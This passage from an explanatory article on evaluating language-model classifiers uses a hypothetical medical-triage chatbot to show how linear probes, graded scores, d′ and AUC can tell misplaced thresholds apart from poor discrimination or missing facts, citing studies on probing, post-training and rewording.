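If a model gives a heart attack and a pulled muscle the same score, no threshold can separate them. The developer has to improve the ranking, and the fix depends on why the ranking is poor. The patient's message may leave out the facts that distinguish the two conditions. The model may not have learned what those facts mean, even when the message includes them. Or the model may distinguish the two conditions in its internal activity but base its answer on something else.

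If facts about the case are missing, the service needs to ask a follow-up question or obtain a measurement. If the model lacks the knowledge, it needs training in the subject. If the model's internal activity already contains the evidence, more medical training may not help, and the developer should change how the model turns that activity into an answer.

### Looking for unused evidence with a probe

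A linear probe tests whether a model's internal activity separates positive from negative cases. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. The evaluator records the list from one layer at one position, usually just before the answer, for cases whose right answers are known. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

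Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The evaluator then applies the probe to new cases and calculates an AUC, as for any other graded score.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares the probe with the model's margin, which is the difference between the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" before it answers. When a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUCs of the probe and the margin indicate why.

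| AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Likely fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Misplaced threshold | Move the cut-off |
| Near 0.5 | High | Answers don't use evidence that the model represents | Change how the model forms its answer |
| Low | Low | Facts are missing, or the model doesn't represent them | Better information, or training in the subject |

The main example is the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which judged whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. It answered Yes to all 600 valid conclusions and all 600 invalid ones. Yet its margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. Every margin lay on the Yes side, on average 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the answer would switch.

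A cut-off fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, about the best possible with an AUC of 0.887 under the equal-variance model. The probe reached 90%, so moving the threshold recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points between the answers and the probe. The other nine needed better discrimination. Letting the model write out its reasoning also raised accuracy to 90%, so this is worth trying before retraining.

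In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores, but a misplaced threshold keeps it from showing in the model's answers.

Comparing the margin with the probe can also show that there is nothing to recover. In another task, an ant makes four to six moves on a grid, and Qwen3-0.6B has to judge where it ends up. The AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. The prompt lists every move, but the model fails to work out the position, so a new threshold would not help.

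Models differ in how much of their error comes from poor discrimination and how much from a misplaced threshold. In a synthetic image-comparison test in *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), adjusting the output scores of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images as well as text, closed the gap between its answers and a probe. The same adjustment left a gap of about 20 percentage points in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. On more realistic matching tasks, the gap was small in all six models.

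Probe results can be misleading. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. Much of the original probe's success therefore didn't depend on logic. A failed probe doesn't prove the evidence is absent, since the model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Like steering, probes need access to the model's internal activity.

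### Answers that rank cases in reverse

*Represented but misread*, whose base-rate experiment appeared earlier, found a fault that no threshold can explain. It compared how well probes and the models' own answers could tell whether a text was written by AI, in the same six base models and their post-trained versions. The table gives the median d′ across models, with AI texts as the positive cases.

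| Source of the score | Short chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Base models' answers | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Post-trained models' answers | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The study calculates d′ from the AUC of the graded answers, so d′ doesn't depend on the threshold. A negative d′ means the model tends to give the higher "AI" score to the human text. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B on newspaper articles, d′ was −1.01, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. Lowering its threshold would label more texts as AI, but human texts would tend to cross it first.

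Swapping the two answers would raise that AUC to 0.76, but the swap wouldn't be safe on other texts. The post-trained OLMo 2 has a d′ of −0.45 on newspaper articles and +0.28 on chat messages, so a swap that improved its judgement of articles would worsen its judgement of messages.

The task isn't especially hard, since a simple word-frequency classifier did at least as well as the typical probe on all three kinds of text. But the useful cues differ from one kind of text to another. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages in reverse, with a median d′ of −0.46. A reversed ranking can therefore come from applying a rule that works for one kind of text to another.

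### Post-training can weaken a judgement or repair it

On the same prompts, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. With the threshold at the midpoint, a drop of 0.34 lowers balanced accuracy by at most about seven percentage points. Only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three prompt wordings tested.

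To find where post-training made the difference, the study copied internal activity between models given the same prompt. On the textbook summaries, the base Apertus model had a d′ of +0.43. After supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies, its d′ was −0.04.

Halfway through the layers, copying the base model's activations on the text into the fine-tuned model left d′ at −0.11. Copying only the activations on the question and answer cue that follow the text raised it to +0.41. By this depth, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text when answering. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations on the text also contributed, so fine-tuning had changed the representation of the text somewhat too.

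Post-training instead improved discrimination on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. Apertus's answers had a d′ of −0.88 before fine-tuning and 4.54 afterwards, the highest value the test could measure. OLMo 2's rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The two base models seem to have mainly represented whether the city and the country belonged together and largely ignored the "not".

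The training data may explain this. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and the study found none that asked whether a text was written by AI. This is only a correlation, but it fits the training experiment described below.

On a third set of statements, about varied facts, OLMo 2 seems to have been limited by what it knew. The base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79 and its probe only 2.15, so the model was leaving little evidence unused. Post-training raised the d′ of the answers only to 1.84.

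The negated statements also show a limit of Villuri and colleagues' explanation. The base version of Apertus answered "False" to nearly all of them, much as Qwen3-0.6B answered "Yes" to every argument. A threshold at the midpoint gives Qwen3-0.6B about 80% accuracy, but under the same model it would give Apertus about 33%, which is worse than always answering "False". Someone who saw only the answers would miss this difference and suspect a misplaced threshold in both. Villuri and colleagues also found reversals when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.03, which they note no threshold can repair.

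### Training on labelled cases

Training on right answers can improve discrimination considerably, but the gain may not extend beyond cases like those in the training set. Dong and colleagues tested this with the four models whose thresholds they had also shifted by distillation. They trained each model on the computed answers to half of the FLIPACT questions and to 263 supplementary questions, then tested it on the other half of FLIPACT, which involved different situations and tools.

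| Model | Slope a (discrimination) | Crossing point τ (threshold) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 1.09 | +2.33 → −0.02 | 0.60 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 1.22 | +1.88 → +0.18 | 0.65 → 0.83 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 1.56 | +2.17 → −0.41 | 0.59 → 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 1.16 | +3.47 → +0.08 | 0.59 → 0.79 |

Training on labels raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points. It also moved the thresholds close to zero, but that explains little of the gain. Distillation had brought gemma-3-12b's crossing point about as close to zero (+0.30), but the model's accuracy was only 0.61. Training on shuffled labels lowered accuracy, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the improvement either.

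The better discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks. On those, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. What the models learned applied to new tools and new situations, but apparently only in questions like FLIPACT's. Training on questions about tools such as humidifiers therefore probably won't improve a model's decisions about calling software tools.

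*Represented but misread* shows that training on labels can reverse a ranking. The study fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgements of whether a German news text was written by AI. These judgements had correct labels in one version and random labels in another.

| Test texts | d′ without added judgements | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
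|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | −0.30 | +0.13 | +4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | +2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | +0.03 | +1.39 |
| Short chat messages | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made judgements of chat messages worse than chance. Yet a probe could separate the chat messages about as well after training (d′ = 1.32) as before (d′ = 1.42).

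To find out what the model's answers were based on, the study trained a probe on the original base model's representations of the news texts and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe ranked the messages in reverse. After training on correct labels, the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Training on correct labels had linked the answers to a cue that the model already represented, but that cue was misleading in chat messages.

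The same could happen in triage. A chatbot trained on labelled hospital notes might learn to associate clinical vocabulary with emergencies, and then underestimate the urgency of a case when a frightened patient describes it in casual language. Testing the chatbot on more hospital notes would not reveal the problem.

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt takes less effort than retraining, and it can improve discrimination or correct the threshold. Four worked examples moved Qwen3-0.6B's margins to the middle of the scale but changed their ranking little, so they mostly corrected the threshold. In the authorship study, 16 examples clearly raised d′ in eight of 11 tests on chat messages. They didn't fully correct the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, whose d′ was still −0.27. Developers can use the graded scores to tell which kind of improvement the examples produced.

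### When the description lacks the facts

Training cannot recover a fact that the patient left out. ChatGPT Health, for example, could not separate the two least urgent levels until the vignettes included objective findings. Training on incomplete descriptions may do harm, because it rewards the model for relying on anything in the text that happens to correlate with the label.

One way to check for missing facts is to have experienced clinicians rate the same descriptions. If they can't separate the cases either, the service should collect more information. If they can, the fault is probably in the model.

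The value of a new measurement is easy to estimate if it is independent of the existing evidence within each group of cases and both follow equal-variance normal curves. The values of d′ then combine as

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²).

Suppose a patient's message gives a d′ of 1.0 and vital signs give 1.5. Together they give 1.8, and accuracy with the threshold at the midpoint rises from 69% to 82%. The gain is usually smaller if the vital signs mostly repeat information in the message.

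A follow-up question is useful only if some answer to it would change the advice. Suppose a caller has a 5% chance of an emergency, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the service should recommend hospital above about 9%. One question has a likelihood ratio of 4 if the caller says yes and 0.5 if the caller says no. The chance becomes 17% or 2.6%, so the answer determines the advice. Another question has ratios of 1.5 and 0.8, which give 7.3% or 4.0%. Both are below 9%, so the right advice is to wait either way, and the question isn't worth asking on its own.

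### A fall in accuracy after rewording

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes in wording affect medical decisions when the facts stay the same. Ten physicians and five language models made three yes-or-no decisions about medical cases: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient's message more emotional or more hesitant. The right answer was the majority decision of three physicians on the original version.

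Some rewrites could have changed the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on these cases, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and GPT-4o's by 3.6. MedGemma-27B's fell by only 1.3 points, but it was the least accurate model to begin with.

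An obvious response is to train the models on reworded cases. But the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether rewording has moved the threshold or weakened discrimination. For the full set of cases, the published figures allow a rough split. About 85% of the cases share the same right answer to each question. If A is a model's accuracy on those cases and B its accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = 0.85A + 0.15B

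balanced accuracy = (A + B)/2.

Solving the two equations gives A and B, and the equal-variance formulas then give d′ and the threshold. For GPT-4o's decisions about visits after a gender swap, A is 93% and B is 72%. The last column below gives the size of c. In all these cases, c reflects a bias towards the more common right answer.

| Decision, before and after the gender swap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Lean towards the commoner answer |
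|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, managing at home | 85% → 87% | 0.82 → 0.77 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, seeing a clinician | 96% → 90% | 0.95 → 0.82 | 3.4 → 2.0 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, seeing a clinician | 93% → 79% | 0.91 → 0.75 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, seeing a clinician | 83% → 60% | 0.81 → 0.54 | 1.8 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |

In the decision about managing at home, GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly after the swap, although its advice became more one-sided. Its threshold moved, but its discrimination hardly changed. In the decisions about seeing a clinician, most of the loss came from poorer discrimination, and DeepSeek-R1-32B could barely separate the cases. A single figure for "robustness to rewording" would not show this difference.

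Two of the published examples also suggest more than a shift in threshold. In one, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for a test. All five models agreed, but they recommended a test when the message was rewritten to sound more hesitant. In the other, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week, and the physicians wanted a visit and a test. After a hesitant rewrite, four of the five models recommended neither. The hesitant wording made these four models more willing to order a test for one patient and less willing for the other, so no single adjustment would correct both errors. But two chosen examples don't show how common the pattern is.

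Even a measured fall in d′ may come from differing thresholds. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2.0 whatever the wording, but its c is −1 for patients who write emotionally and +1 for patients who write calmly. If half the patients write each way, the combined hit rate is 74% and the combined false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. The model ranks patients well within each group, but the combined d′ is lower because the groups have different thresholds.

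Evaluators can tell whether a message's writing style affects the model's discrimination or only its threshold by calculating d′ separately for each style, ideally from graded scores. If d′ is high for every style and only the thresholds differ, the developer can train on pairs of messages that state the same facts in different styles, and reward the model for giving both the same score. If d′ is lower for one style, the model also needs examples in that style that show which facts should determine the advice.

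### Choosing training data for two chatbots

Suppose two more invented triage chatbots, F and G, have the same balanced accuracy.

| Chatbot | AUC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.65 | 61% | 39% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| G | 0.95 | 22% | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.88 |

F and G both miss many emergencies, so their developers might train both on extra examples of missed emergencies. If this only lowered their thresholds until each caught 90% of emergencies, it would fix G, which would send 15% of minor complaints to hospital, but make F almost useless, because F would send 77%.

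F's developers should start by giving the same descriptions to clinicians. If the clinicians do much better than F, a probe can help show what F needs. A probe with an AUC of 0.66 suggests that F hasn't learned the medicine, in which case F needs a broad set of labelled cases covering many conditions. If the AUC is 0.93, F seems to represent the evidence but not use it. The developers could then try having F write out its reasoning, or giving it worked examples, before training it on perhaps a couple of thousand labelled decisions. That number was enough for OLMo 2 to judge news texts, but triage may need more.

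Either way, the cases should make it hard to get the right answer from an irrelevant cue. FLIPACT does this by showing the same tool in two states that call for opposite answers. A medical version could describe a temperature of 38.5°C in a patient having chemotherapy, for whom it can be an emergency, and in an otherwise healthy adult, for whom it usually isn't. The two cases should otherwise be worded identically.

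Such pairs also work as a test when nobody can examine the model's internal activity. If F gives both patients the same score, its scoring doesn't take the chemotherapy into account. If F sends both to hospital but gives the patient having chemotherapy a higher score, its scoring does take the chemotherapy into account and its threshold is too low.

F's training set should also include the kinds of writing its users produce, such as short chat messages, long worried accounts and notes from carers. Its developers should keep at least one kind of writing and several medical conditions out of training and test on them separately. Otherwise a rise in AUC could hide a reversal like the one in the authorship study.

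G needs no medical training. If the service can read G's scores, about fifty labelled cases are enough for a first estimate of the cut-off, with further cases to check it. The cases should resemble those of the service's real callers and include both emergencies and minor complaints. The developers should choose the cut-off from the agreed weight of each type of error and the local prevalence.

If G's written advice gives no usable score and its developers have to change the model itself, they should train it on emergencies and on minor complaints that resemble them. The rewards should reflect the agreed costs, adjusted for the mix of training cases. The developers should then measure the AUC again. If the hit rate rises and the AUC stays near 0.95, the training has moved the threshold as intended. If the AUC falls, the training has made G worse at ranking emergencies above minor complaints,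 and an earlier version of the model with a different cut-off may be the better choice.
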